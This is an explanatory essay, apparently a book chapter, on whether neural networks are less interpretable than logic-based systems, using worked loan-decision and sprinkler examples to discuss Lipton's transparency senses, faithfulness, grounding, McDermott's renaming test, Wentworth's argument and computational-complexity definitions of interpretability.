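# Are neural networks less interpretable than logic-based systems?

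## What is being compared, and what does "interpretable" mean?

Logic-based AI, also called symbolic AI, holds knowledge in explicit symbols and combines them by rules. The symbols may stand for facts about a patient or a borrower, and the rules may be formulas, if-then statements, decision trees or logic programs. A neural network holds its knowledge in numbers called weights, which it uses to compute through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. A training procedure nearly always sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are correct often enough. Logic-based systems are usually considered transparent and neural networks opaque.

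Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how a system produces its outputs. This could mean working through the whole system by hand, stating what one part of it means, or explaining a single decision to a customer. A system can allow one of these but not the others.

### One loan decision in three forms

Suppose a lender looks at three yes/no facts: whether the applicant has a steady income, a clean repayment record, and a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the applicant does not). A rule joins a condition to a conclusion, and the lender's policy takes two of them:

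1. If the applicant has a steady income and a clean record, grant the loan.
2. If the applicant has a steady income and a guarantor, grant the loan.

The lender refuses anyone who satisfies neither rule. An applicant with a steady income, a blemished record and a guarantor fails rule 1 because of the record but satisfies rule 2, so the lender grants the loan.

A decision tree arranges the same policy as a series of questions in which each answer selects the next branch. The first question is about income, where "no" leads to refusal and "yes" leads to the question about the record. If the record is clean, the result is a loan. Otherwise the next question is about the guarantor, where "yes" leads to a loan and "no" to refusal. The applicant's path is yes, no, yes, which leads to a loan.

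For the network, write 1 for yes and 0 for no. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In the simplest version it then outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Three such neurons are enough:

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Outputs 1 if the sum exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × income + 1 × record | 1.5 |
| B | 1 × income + 1 × guarantor | 1.5 |
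| Output | 1 × A + 1 × B | 0.5 |

For the same applicant, neuron A receives 1 + 0 = 1 and outputs 0. Neuron B receives 1 + 1 = 2 and outputs 1. The output neuron receives 0 + 1 = 1, which exceeds 0.5, so the answer is again a loan. The rules, the tree and the network also agree on the other seven possible applicants. Networks in practical use have far more neurons, and most use a smoother function than a hard threshold, but they do the same kind of arithmetic.

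### Form and origin

This little network is easy to read because its weights came from the rules. Neuron A is rule 1 in numbers, neuron B is rule 2, and the output neuron is an "or". The form of a representation (symbols or weights) is therefore separate from its origin (a person wrote it, or a program learned it from data). The familiar comparison between handwritten rules and a trained network changes both at once, so it cannot show which one makes the network harder to interpret.

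Mixed cases are fairly common. Programs often learn decision trees from data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa et al. (2026) test ordinary learned trees alongside a method that searches for provably minimal ones, and alongside symbolic regression, which looks for a short formula that fits the data. There have also been networks wired by hand rather than trained since the field began in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described small ones that compute logical functions. *Tracr* (2023) automates the wiring by compiling a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) did the reverse, training a modified transformer as usual and then automatically converting it into a Python program.

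*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses more directly whether weights themselves are the obstacle. The researchers had a language model write the weights of small transformers in code, without any training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, every run with the strongest language model reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples, and the smallest accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. The network that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeats a three-neuron block that carries out Euclid's method of subtracting the smaller number from the larger. To check readability, the researchers had one session of a language model describe each network in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild it from the description alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic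 networks were fully accurate.

Language models in the control runs solved those tasks without any description, but the networks they produced were about 2,000 times the size of the originals, compared with 1.7 times with the description. The descriptions therefore did carry information about the particular network. But the readers in this test were language models, not people, and the tasks have textbook algorithms. Sentiment classification has no such algorithm, and the untrained networks for it relied on crude devices such as a list of 1,515 word patterns. The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that a computation in weights can have a short and accurate description when its maker had a describable procedure in mind. Training does not guarantee that such a description exists.

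### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that anyone making a claim about it should specify which one they mean. It distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training.

**Simulatability** means that a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time, and so predict the output without running the system. The loan rules and the three-neuron network are both simulatable. Larger models may not be, and Lipton noted that size can mean either the size of the whole model or the amount of computation needed for one case. A tree with twenty levels of yes/no questions can have over a million endings, yet any single case takes only twenty answers, so a person can follow each decision without understanding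 the whole tree.

The philosopher Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that being able to trace one path through a program is not enough to make it transparent. Otherwise, a program would count as transparent merely because its quickest failure message is easy to follow. Requiring a person to trace every path doesn't work either, because there may be infinitely many inputs. On her view, the person needs to know how the parts relate, which is different from having traced many cases.

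**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. Lipton's example is a decision tree node described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Even a short rule fails this test if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton also warned that a stated meaning can be fragile. In a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs), the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

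**Algorithmic transparency** concerns whether we can tell what the training procedure will produce if we run it again on new data. For a linear model, we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning (training networks with many layers) offered no comparable guarantee, and this has not changed much. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is optimistic about the prospects for such a theory, but it starts from the lack of any unified account of why or how trained networks succeed. Convergence proofs exist for networks idealised as extremely wide, but *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) points out that networks of practical size often learn in ways those proofs do not capture. The question does not arise for rules that a person wrote, since there was no training.

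Papers define even these terms differently. Billa and colleagues adopt Lipton's three names but describe algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output. Taken literally, that definition covers any network with published weights, which nearly reverses Lipton's verdict. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) widens the term in a different way, counting released code and a documented training procedure towards understanding a model. From here on, the three names have Lipton's meanings.

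### Are linear models more interpretable than deep ones?

Lipton separated the senses to examine the belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He accepts this belief for algorithmic transparency, but otherwise the answer depends on the model. A linear model with many thousands of inputs is no longer simulatable, and one whose inputs are elaborate constructions is no longer decomposable. Linear models often need such inputs, because they tend to require hand-engineered features to reach accuracy similar to that of deep networks, which can work on raw or lightly processed data. Lipton cites his own work on clinical records, where linear models approached a neural network's accuracy only with hand-engineered features.

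Even a tiny linear model can be harder to use than it looks. Lenders often rely on logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) works through a model in which one input has a weight of 1.61, which means that one more unit of that input multiplies the odds of default by five. That raises a borrower's risk from 10% to about 36%, or from 25% to about 62%, which is past the 50% line that marks "high risk" in the paper's example. The model is decomposable, since the weight has an exact meaning, but the change in a borrower's risk also depends on the risk they started with. When the researchers surveyed AI specialists at a bank, the most common answer about the size of such changes was "don't know".

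Lipton's argument has a limit, though. It compares linear and deep models at similar accuracy on hard problems. Where a short weighted sum over plain inputs does the job, that sum is easier to understand in all three senses, and nothing he wrote suggests otherwise. He extends the same treatment to logic: neither rule-based systems nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact network. Here "compact" matters a good deal, because the networks that worry people are seldom compact. (Size is also not the only measure of difficulty: computer scientists ask how much computation an explanation takes in the worst case.)

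### Explanations after the fact, faithfulness and grounding

A **post-hoc explanation** gives useful information about an output without necessarily revealing the mechanism that produced it. It may be a sentence, a list of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most affect the answer if they changed. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a refused loan applicant, who may not care about the model as a whole but wants to know what to improve next time or which premise to contest. Lipton thought deep networks have some advantage in this kind of explanation because they learn rich internal representations that researchers can visualise or put into words. People are also interpretable mainly in this sense, because we rely on the reasons they give and don't inspect their neurons.

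An explanation can be convincing but wrong, so *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from **faithfulness** (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). When an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a weaker behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from a stronger explanatory faithfulness, where their steps also match.

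The loan policy shows the gap. Here is a second network for it:

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Outputs 1 if the sum exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 × income + 0.8 × record + 0.7 × guarantor | 1.2 |
| Q | −1.1 × income + 0.6 × record + 0.5 × guarantor | 0.3 |
| Output | 1.4 × P − 1.7 × Q | 0.6 |

The second network makes the same decision as the two rules for all eight possible applicants. But neuron P outputs 1 when at least two of the three facts hold, and neuron Q outputs 1 when the applicant lacks a steady income and has at least one of the other two. In effect, the network approves anyone with at least two of the facts, then rejects those without a steady income. "Rule 2 applied" correctly predicts the network's output but misdescribes how the network reached it. That may not matter to an applicant, but it should matter to an engineer, because deleting neuron B from the first network disables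 only rule 2, while deleting neuron Q from the second makes the lender grant loans to some applicants with no steady income.

In the chapters that follow, a faithful explanation is one that describes the computation the system performs, and so shows a person how it really reached its decision. Faithfulness is hard to establish for a large model, so researchers rely on indirect measures. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

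**Grounding** is the correspondence between an internal symbol or activation and the thing in the world it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the grounding problem in 1990, specifically about symbolic AI. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells his example of someone who knows no Chinese looking up a string of characters in a Chinese dictionary and finding only more strings. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) quotes his question of how such tokens could be "grounded in anything but other meaningless symbols".

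A symbol in the lender's rules may not track what its name suggests. The two rules don't define "steady income", which could mean a permanent job, three payslips or a box that a clerk ticked, and a reader may overlook this because the name is familiar. Labels that researchers attach to parts of a network can have the same problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) separates causal faithfulness, where an explanation identifies the right internal variable and its effect, from semantic faithfulness, where the human description of that variable is also correct, so a causally faithful explanation can still describe the variable wrongly.

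### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which cut across Lipton's categories and apply to ordinary software as well as learned models. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, such as the lender's policy. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, which an engineer can use to work out which part to change. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on particular hardware. Someone would need it to find out that an applicant was refused because a form went into the wrong file.

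Having one of these kinds of transparency does not guarantee another. Climate modellers wrote their programs themselves, but years of local patches can obscure which algorithm the whole program now carries out. Cosmologists discovered coding errors in standard software only when a survey team computed the same quantity with two separate packages and compared the results. Reading the code will not reveal that cosmic rays have flipped bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope. Creel observes that one can in principle trace every neuron's response to an image in a trained network and still be unable to say what procedure the weights implement. Such a network lacks functional transparency even though all its numbers are available.

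### Specification and formal verification

A **specification** is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, the lender might specify that no applicant without a steady income gets a loan. **Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input or situation covered. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and returns yes or no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that including the environment makes the assumptions explicit. A proof about a device driver, for instance, may assume a certain operating system.

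A very short proof shows that the first loan network refuses every applicant without a steady income. Without that income, neuron A's sum is at most 1, which is below 1.5, so it outputs 0. The same holds for neuron B, so the output neuron receives 0 and the network refuses. The second network also refuses whenever income is 0. In that case, neuron P outputs 1 only if the applicant has both a clean record and a guarantor, but then neuron Q also outputs 1, and the final sum, 1.4 − 1.7, is below the threshold. If P outputs 0, the final sum cannot be positive, so the network still refuses.

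IEEE's introduction, *Formal verification*, contrasts such reasoning with testing, which examines a finite set of runs. With three yes/no facts, the difference hardly matters, because you can test all eight possible applicants. With forty facts, there are more than a trillion. The guarantee also holds only within the assumptions of the formal model. Both proofs are about an input labelled "income". If a clerk enters a 1 there by mistake, the proofs remain valid, but the loan goes to someone with no income.

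## Is logic transparent, or do familiar names make it look so?

Researchers have long recommended logic for systems whose failures could injure people, arguing that people can inspect it. Luke Muehlhauser summarised this view in 2013 in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, but inspecting it allows further checks. Logic-based systems typically allow more of these checks than statistical ones, although developers use logic-based systems less. Muehlhauser presented this view as common but not settled, and ended with his own doubts.

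### The case for logic

One advocate he quotes is Galliers, who wrote in 1988 about systems of interacting agents. She recommended stating a theory as axioms, statements the system takes as given. Readers can then check whether the axioms contradict one another and whether they have consequences that nobody expected when the theory was in English. A logical language also has a precise semantics, meaning exact rules for when each statement is true, so Galliers thought "there can be no ambiguities of interpretation". She found that in ordinary code, the agents' properties are often implicit in the whole program, and nobody can isolate the effect of one part.

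The lender's policy illustrates her point. Suppose a colleague adds a third rule, "if the applicant has a blemished record, refuse the loan". For an applicant with a steady income, a blemished record and a guarantor, rule 2 now grants the loan and the new rule refuses it. A reader, or a program that searches for contradictions, can find this conflict before any such applicant applies. A network's weights contain no separate statements to compare in this way.

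Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument to models that a program learns from data. In their example, a rejected mortgage applicant accuses a bank's algorithm of racial discrimination. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it made its judgments. They thought a decision tree or a Bayesian network would be much more transparent, so an auditor might discover that the algorithm was using addresses in poor areas. (A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable giving its probabilities in light of the variables that point to it.)

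In a footnote to this passage, Muehlhauser wrote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network. He thought 200 logical rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was unsure about 100,000 of each. We can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a claim, and a logic-based system may have no equivalent. One commenter replied that this requires already knowing which node stands for the thing we are asking about.

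He also had doubts about the categories. A programmer can express the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayesian network, so the method's name may not predict how transparent the result is. Some of the transparency may also come from the software people use to inspect the system. If so, the results of comparing two methods through different displays could reflect the displays more than the methods.

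### McDermott's renaming test

The footnote about familiar concepts touches on a much older complaint. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked the habit of giving parts of a program impressive English names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do, which may be very different from what it does. McDermott was an AI researcher himself, and according to Ireson-Paine's short appreciation of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he admitted to the mistakes he was ridiculing.

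In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell quotes the central passage from McDermott. He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. He advised naming the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it carries out some part of understanding.

McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. Programs of the time often used semantic networks, diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links, such as an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats McDermott's suggestion of renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, after which the program contains only the claim that happiness is a G1073. Yudkowsky writes that suggestive English names "don't grow back" if you delete them. When he renames everything else, he gets G1071(G1072, G1073), which could be about hamburgers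 or apples just as easily as happiness.

This is true of a single link, but when there are many, a reader can sometimes work out the missing names. Suppose a program stores a large table of sums of whole numbers from zero upwards, and someone replaces each numeral with its own random string. One string leaves every other string unchanged when added to it, so it must be zero. Only one of the remaining strings is not the sum of two non-zero numbers, so it must be one. Adding one to itself gives two, and the reader can recover the rest by continuing to add one. Each symbol's relations to the others reveal its place in the system, which is enough to identify a number, but they don't reveal whether the program was counting sheep or pebbles.

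Neural network research has wishful names too. Mitchell points out that the word "neural" suggests a closer resemblance to the brain than exists. Researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension, and she argues that the tests don't measure those skills in general. But an ordinary network's internal parts come without names, whereas a programmer has to name the symbols in a logic-based system.

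### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, used the renaming test to argue against the common view in a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to explain causal reasoning. The season affects how often it rains and how often someone runs a sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can wet the sidewalk, which makes it slippery. This model is probabilistic rather than a set of logical rules, but Wentworth makes the same claim about both.

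Wentworth argues that much of the model's apparent interpretability comes from its labels, which don't affect the calculations. The same code could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect someone's sleep, and how the quality of sleep affects the next day's productivity. If we replaced the labels with random strings, he says, the model would have the same content but look much less interpretable.

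He then considers the objection that this is unfair, because nobody built the model to connect its labels to real things. He agrees that this isn't the model's job, but says making that connection is "exactly what interpretability is all about". A typical success in studying a neural network would be to find a neuron that responds reliably to trees and nothing else. The equivalent task for a logical or probabilistic model is to take a variable, ignore its label, and work out what it corresponds to. Wentworth thinks we are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. A programmer can label a node "tree", but the label doesn't help anyone check that the node tracks trees.

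He even suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is the more capable method, because people may wrongly assume they know what a node called "sprinkler" means, but are unlikely to assume this about an unlabelled neuron.

This argument depends largely on his definition of interpretability. If interpretability only means matching internal parts to external things, then a label that doesn't help with the matching doesn't make a system more interpretable. The previous chapter's definition was broader and included being able to follow a calculation from start to finish, so we should check what a reader loses when the names are removed.

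### The sprinkler example in numbers

This version of the model uses invented probabilities and has only two seasons. Within each season, rain and the sprinkler are independent.

| Original name | Random name | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| Spring (if false, it is summer) | G41 | 0.5 |
| Rain | G07 | 0.4 if G41 is true, 0.1 if false |
| Sprinkler on | G88 | 0.2 if G41 is true, 0.5 if false |
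| Sidewalk wet | G23 | 1 if G07 or G88 is true, otherwise 0 |
| Sidewalk slippery | G65 | 0.8 if G23 is true, otherwise 0 |

Suppose we see a wet sidewalk and want to know whether it rained. Averaged over the two seasons, the probability of rain is 0.25. The sidewalk stays dry with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in spring and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in summer, for an average of 0.465, so it is wet with probability 0.535. Rain always wets the sidewalk, so the probability that it rained is 0.25 / 0.535, or about 47%.

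Now suppose we learn that the sprinkler was on. The probability that the sprinkler runs is 0.35, and the probability that it runs and it also rains is (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.065. The probability of rain falls to 0.065 / 0.35, or about 19%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water and its being on makes summer more likely.

The model can also show what happens if we turn the sprinkler on ourselves. In that case, its being on is no evidence about the season, so the probability of rain stays at 25%. The main attraction of Pearl's approach is that it distinguishes seeing something happen from making it happen.

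With the random names, the probability of G07 is 47% once we know that G23 is true, and 19% once we also know that G88 is true. If we set G88 to true ourselves, it is 25%. The arithmetic is unchanged, so we can use the renamed model to answer every question we could answer with the original. But a reader can no longer tell that the answers concern the weather.

A reader who knew that the model was about a sidewalk could recover some of the names by looking up how often it rained and how often the sprinkler ran, then matching those frequencies to G07 (25%) and G88 (35%). This works only because the two causes have different probabilities.

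Suppose the sprinkler also runs with probability 0.4 in spring and 0.1 in summer. A spring day with G07 true and G88 false then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, and so does a spring day with G07 false and G88 true. Swapping the two causes leaves the probability of every other combination unchanged too. If the sidewalk is wet, each cause has a probability of about 60%. Even with weather records, the reader can no longer tell from the model which of them is rain. The reader would have to look outside the model, perhaps for a cable that connects one of the nodes to a rain gauge.

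### What ties a symbol to the world?

Philosophers have a more general version of this problem, which doesn't need two causes with matching probabilities. In the best-known form, Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that we can change what all the words in a theory refer to without changing which sentences are true. Suppose a database contains the true statements "Ann has a steady income" and "Ann is Bob's guarantor". Now let "Ann" refer to Bob and "Bob" refer to Ann. Let "has a steady income" apply to Bob instead of Ann, and let "is the guarantor of" hold from Bob to Ann. Both statements are still true, although every name and predicate in them has changed its reference. We can do the same with a theory of any size, provided that we adjust the predicates along with the names.

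Galliers was therefore only partly right that logic leaves no ambiguity. Its semantics gives "and", "not" and "all" exact meanings. For any other word, someone has to decide what it refers to before the semantics can determine what follows.

Researchers who tried to write down common sense in logic also faced this question. McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, describes Patrick Hayes's proposal to put everyday knowledge of the physical world into first-order logic, which has symbols for objects, their properties and their relations. Hayes hoped that a formal semantics would let researchers study what the statements meant without tying them to any particular program. McDermott had once advocated writing common sense in logic, but by 1987 his conclusions were mostly negative. His main complaint was that too little everyday reasoning is deduction, a separate point from his earlier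 one about names.

Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which the previous chapter introduced with the Chinese dictionary, is the problem of how a system's symbols could be connected to the world. In 1990 he proposed starting with a small set of symbols that the system can apply using its senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes can then learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the new symbol inherits its connection to the world from the other two. Harnad suggested neural networks as one way to learn the first set. On his account, a logical system may need something like a network before its symbols mean anything to the system itself.

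Harnad asks how symbols could mean something to the system, independently of what people read into them. Wentworth's slightly different question is how a person can find out what the symbols track. An engineer who installed the rain gauge knows what G07 tracks, whether or not the program understands rain. A person may therefore be able to interpret a system that Harnad would regard as ungrounded.

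### Which parts of interpretability survive renaming?

Several commenters on Wentworth's post objected that he had conflated two questions: how a system's internal parts combine to produce an output, and what those parts correspond to in the world. One commenter accepted that the two kinds of system are fairly similar on the second question, but thought decision trees and similar models are much more interpretable than neural networks on the first.

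The loan policy supports the distinction. After renaming, its two rules might be:

1. If G1 and G2 are true, output 1.
2. If G1 and G3 are true, output 1.

A person can still work through every case by hand, so in Lipton's terms the policy remains simulatable. They can also prove that the output is never 1 when G1 is false. But the policy is no longer decomposable, because nobody can state what G1 means. An applicant who is told "we refused you because G1 was false" cannot contest the decision, and a manager cannot tell whether the proof rules out the right thing.

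The three-neuron network passes the same test, since its neurons were already called A and B. Readable steps seem to depend on having few parts and simple connections, which small networks can have too. The objection therefore succeeds against Wentworth's narrow definition of interpretability, but it doesn't show that logic is always easier to follow.

Another commenter argued that when we build a Bayesian network ourselves, we already know how it does inference. If we discovered that a trained neural network was running a known algorithm for probabilistic reasoning over a huge Bayesian network, that would be great progress, even if we still didn't understand the huge network. The commenter added that a fixed method of inference limits what the system can do, so there is less for a person to inspect.

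This seems to be one of the better replies, because the advantage survives renaming. A reader who has no idea what G07 stands for still knows that 0.4 is its probability when G41 is true. The weight of 0.9 in the previous chapter's second loan network has no such reading on its own. Rules have a similar advantage. Deleting a rule from the lender's original policy can only remove approvals, whatever the symbols mean, whereas deleting neuron Q from that network adds some. (This is less simple once rules have exceptions, because deleting an exception can also add approvals.)

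A reply in the thread partly accepted the point. Setting aside the inference algorithm, a Bayesian network and a neural network are both circuits in which each part depends directly on only a few others or on the layer before. Knowing the algorithm tells us how the system uses its knowledge, but we would still have to find out what that knowledge is, which may be most of the difficulty in a large learned model.

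A system could also satisfy Wentworth's definition and still be too large for people to understand. One commenter imagined a Bayesian network with a billion nodes, each accurately described in a few paragraphs. Every symbol would have a known connection to the world, so Wentworth's task would be complete. But people would still be overwhelmed by the number of nodes, and could not safely trust the system with important decisions just because its labels were correct. Knowing what the parts mean is necessary for some purposes, but interpretability involves more than that.

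### Builders, sensors and data

Some commenters thought the renaming test discards useful information. When people build a logical system by hand, they decide what each symbol represents and how it connects to the inputs. For example, "season" may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. On this view, the label is a record of that connection.

This is right about symbols with a documented source. If the valve sensor sticks, an engineer who knows where "sprinkler" comes from can check the valve. A neural network trained on the same readings might learn to ignore the sensor when other evidence contradicts it. That could make the network more reliable, but an engineer may struggle to discover when it is doing so. The author of a handwritten program can also include a response to a fault that has never occurred and so isn't in any training data.

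Wentworth answered that the variables in large programs written by people also drift away from what they are supposed to represent, as in other large systems, and he thinks many ordinary bugs are examples of this. But he also said that the problem is much more severe in automatically generated systems of the same size. A commenter replied that this concedes the main point, since nobody had claimed that handwritten systems were perfectly interpretable. Wentworth does concede a lot, but about a system's origin rather than its form, a distinction made in the earlier chapter. The post's title compares deep learning with logic, while his answer compares learned systems with handwritten ones. The concession shows that origin affects interpretability, but it is little evidence about whether symbols are easier to understand than weights when a program learned both.

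Another reply was that labels come with the data. Someone who learns a model from weather records starts with a column called "rainfall", and on this view deleting the name changes the content, because the result is no longer a model of a known process. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that random names leave the content unchanged. But it applies equally to neural networks, whose inputs come from the same columns. It also doesn't cover hidden variables, which are created during training and have no column in the data. In most large learned models, the hidden parts are the ones that people have trouble interpreting.

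One exchange was about a crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. Its defender called it interpretable but unreliable, because anyone who reads the program can predict that it will fail in autumn. A critic replied that it isn't interpretable as a tree detector, since it doesn't track trees. Both claims can be true, because the program's behavior is predictable from its code, but "green detector" would be a more accurate name for it.

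But the reader discovered the mistake by reading the program. If the symbol were renamed G12, the rule might be "G12 is true if at least a third of the pixels are green". A reader could work out a better name than the original from this rule, because it is short and defined in terms of pixels, whose meaning we already know. This suggests that readable steps and grounding are less separate than the commenters supposed, because readable steps can help a person find out what a symbol tracks.

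When the rule is too long to read, we can show the program many pictures and see when G12 is true. Researchers can do the same with a neuron, so in this case a logical symbol has no advantage over a neuron, as Wentworth claimed. A symbol with no connection to any input is harder to interpret than either, because we can't test it this way. We can't show McDermott's semantic network a picture to find out whether HAPPINESS means happiness.

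(Joining a logical system to a neural network gives its symbols a connection to the inputs, but a later chapter shows that training can attach them to the wrong things.)

### Does the comparison have to be at equal capability?

The simplest objection to Wentworth is that the logical model will often be smaller. A commenter on his post imagined a task that needs M unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic program (a probability model written as computer code) and N in a deep learning model. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously more interpretable and Wentworth's title is wrong. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, neither is interpretable, even though the probabilistic model is a thousand times smaller. The commenter thought a more defensible title would say that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

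Wentworth answered that we should compare systems that can solve the same problems. A logical system can in principle do whatever a neural network can, because in the worst case a programmer could write the network out in logic. But people cannot write a system of that size by hand. A program would have to generate most of it, and then the symbols would start out without meanings, as neurons do.

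It is easy to write a small network out in logic. The second loan network becomes three rules:

1. P is true if at least two of the three facts hold.
2. Q is true if the applicant has no steady income, but has a clean record or a guarantor.
3. Grant the loan if P is true and Q is false.

These rules are a logic-based system by any ordinary definition, and they make the same decisions as the lender's two rules. But they state the policy in a roundabout way, and P and Q correspond to nothing a lender would recognise. With only three inputs, a reader can untangle them in a minute or two. A large network translated into logic would have the same defect many times over, so using logic does not by itself guarantee that the parts will make sense.

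Still, the worst case may not be typical of logical systems. A commenter who works on probabilistic programming said that in most learned models of this kind, researchers restrict the search to structures that people can understand. For example, a well-known model of handwritten characters builds each one out of pen strokes. The commenter also hoped that language models could supply informative names for the parts, as they have begun to do for code stripped of its names. The reply was that a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than a model of handwriting, and that neither the structure nor the naming was likely to remain manageable. Neither person could point to a system of that size. Automatic names would also need McDermott's test, because a language model can produce a wishful mnemonic as easily as a programmer can.

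Whether the small logical model exists depends on the task. Another commenter expected probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as deep networks, except when people understand a process well enough to describe it briefly, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn. The lender's policy is an even easier case, because the lender chose it. When a small set of rules does everything the task requires, comparing the two methods at equal capability favours logic, and Wentworth's answer is not a defence of the neural network.

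His answer is stronger for tasks such as recognising trees in photographs. A short rule about green pixels is readable, but it fails when leaves change colour in autumn. Choosing the readable rule may be sensible, but it is a less capable system, so we can't use the comparison to judge which method is easier to interpret when both do the same work.

One commenter argued that useful models need not be opaque, citing a game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software and an epidemic simulator. Each is a large symbolic model of some part of the world, and perhaps no single person understands all of it. But people wrote these systems piece by piece and can still look up what each piece is for. They are good evidence that symbolic systems can grow well beyond five parameters without becoming as opaque as a trained network. However, because people wrote them, they cannot show how opaque a learned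 symbolic system of the same size would be.

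## Is a logical model computationally easier to explain?

So far, the comparison has depended on judgments about what a reader would find clear. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, instead defined one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less time to answer questions about its decisions. They wanted to see whether common beliefs, such as the belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, could be proved under this definition.

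They considered models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, and compared three classes:

- A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin, so different paths can share later questions. No path asks about the same input twice. Decision trees are a special case.
- A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it is a linear model.
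- A multilayer network has further neurons between the inputs and the output. Each of these outputs its weighted sum plus a constant, or 0 if the result is negative.

### Four questions about one decision

Take the formula "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" and the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1. The output is 1, because x3 and x4 are both 1. Barceló and colleagues study four questions, which they call queries:

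1. **Minimum change:** how few inputs must we flip to change the output? Here the answer is one, since flipping either x3 or x4 is enough. A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to improve is asking this question.
2. **Checking a sufficient reason:** do these inputs settle the matter? A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values alone fix the output, whatever the other inputs are. The set {x3, x4} is one. The set {x1, x3} isn't, because the output becomes 0 if x2 and x4 are both 0.
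3. **Minimum sufficient reason:** how small can a sufficient reason be? Here the answer is two, since no single input fixes the output.
4. **Counting completions:** if we fix some inputs and let the rest vary, how many of the possible cases give 1? With x1 fixed at 1, the answer is five out of eight. This is also the probability of a 1 if we toss a fair coin for each of the other inputs.

On the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1, a decision tree that tests the variables in order tests all four. The path is a sufficient reason for the output, because every input with the same values reaches the same leaf. But x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 are enough, so the other two tests are redundant. Using the whole path as an explanation would mean citing x2 = 0 in support of the output, when it can only count against it.

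The redundancy can be much worse. Suppose the formula has ten such pairs, the first nine pairs of inputs are 1 and 0, and the last pair is 1 and 1. The tree tests all twenty inputs, although the last two are enough to determine the output. So a person can follow a path through a tree and still get a poor explanation.

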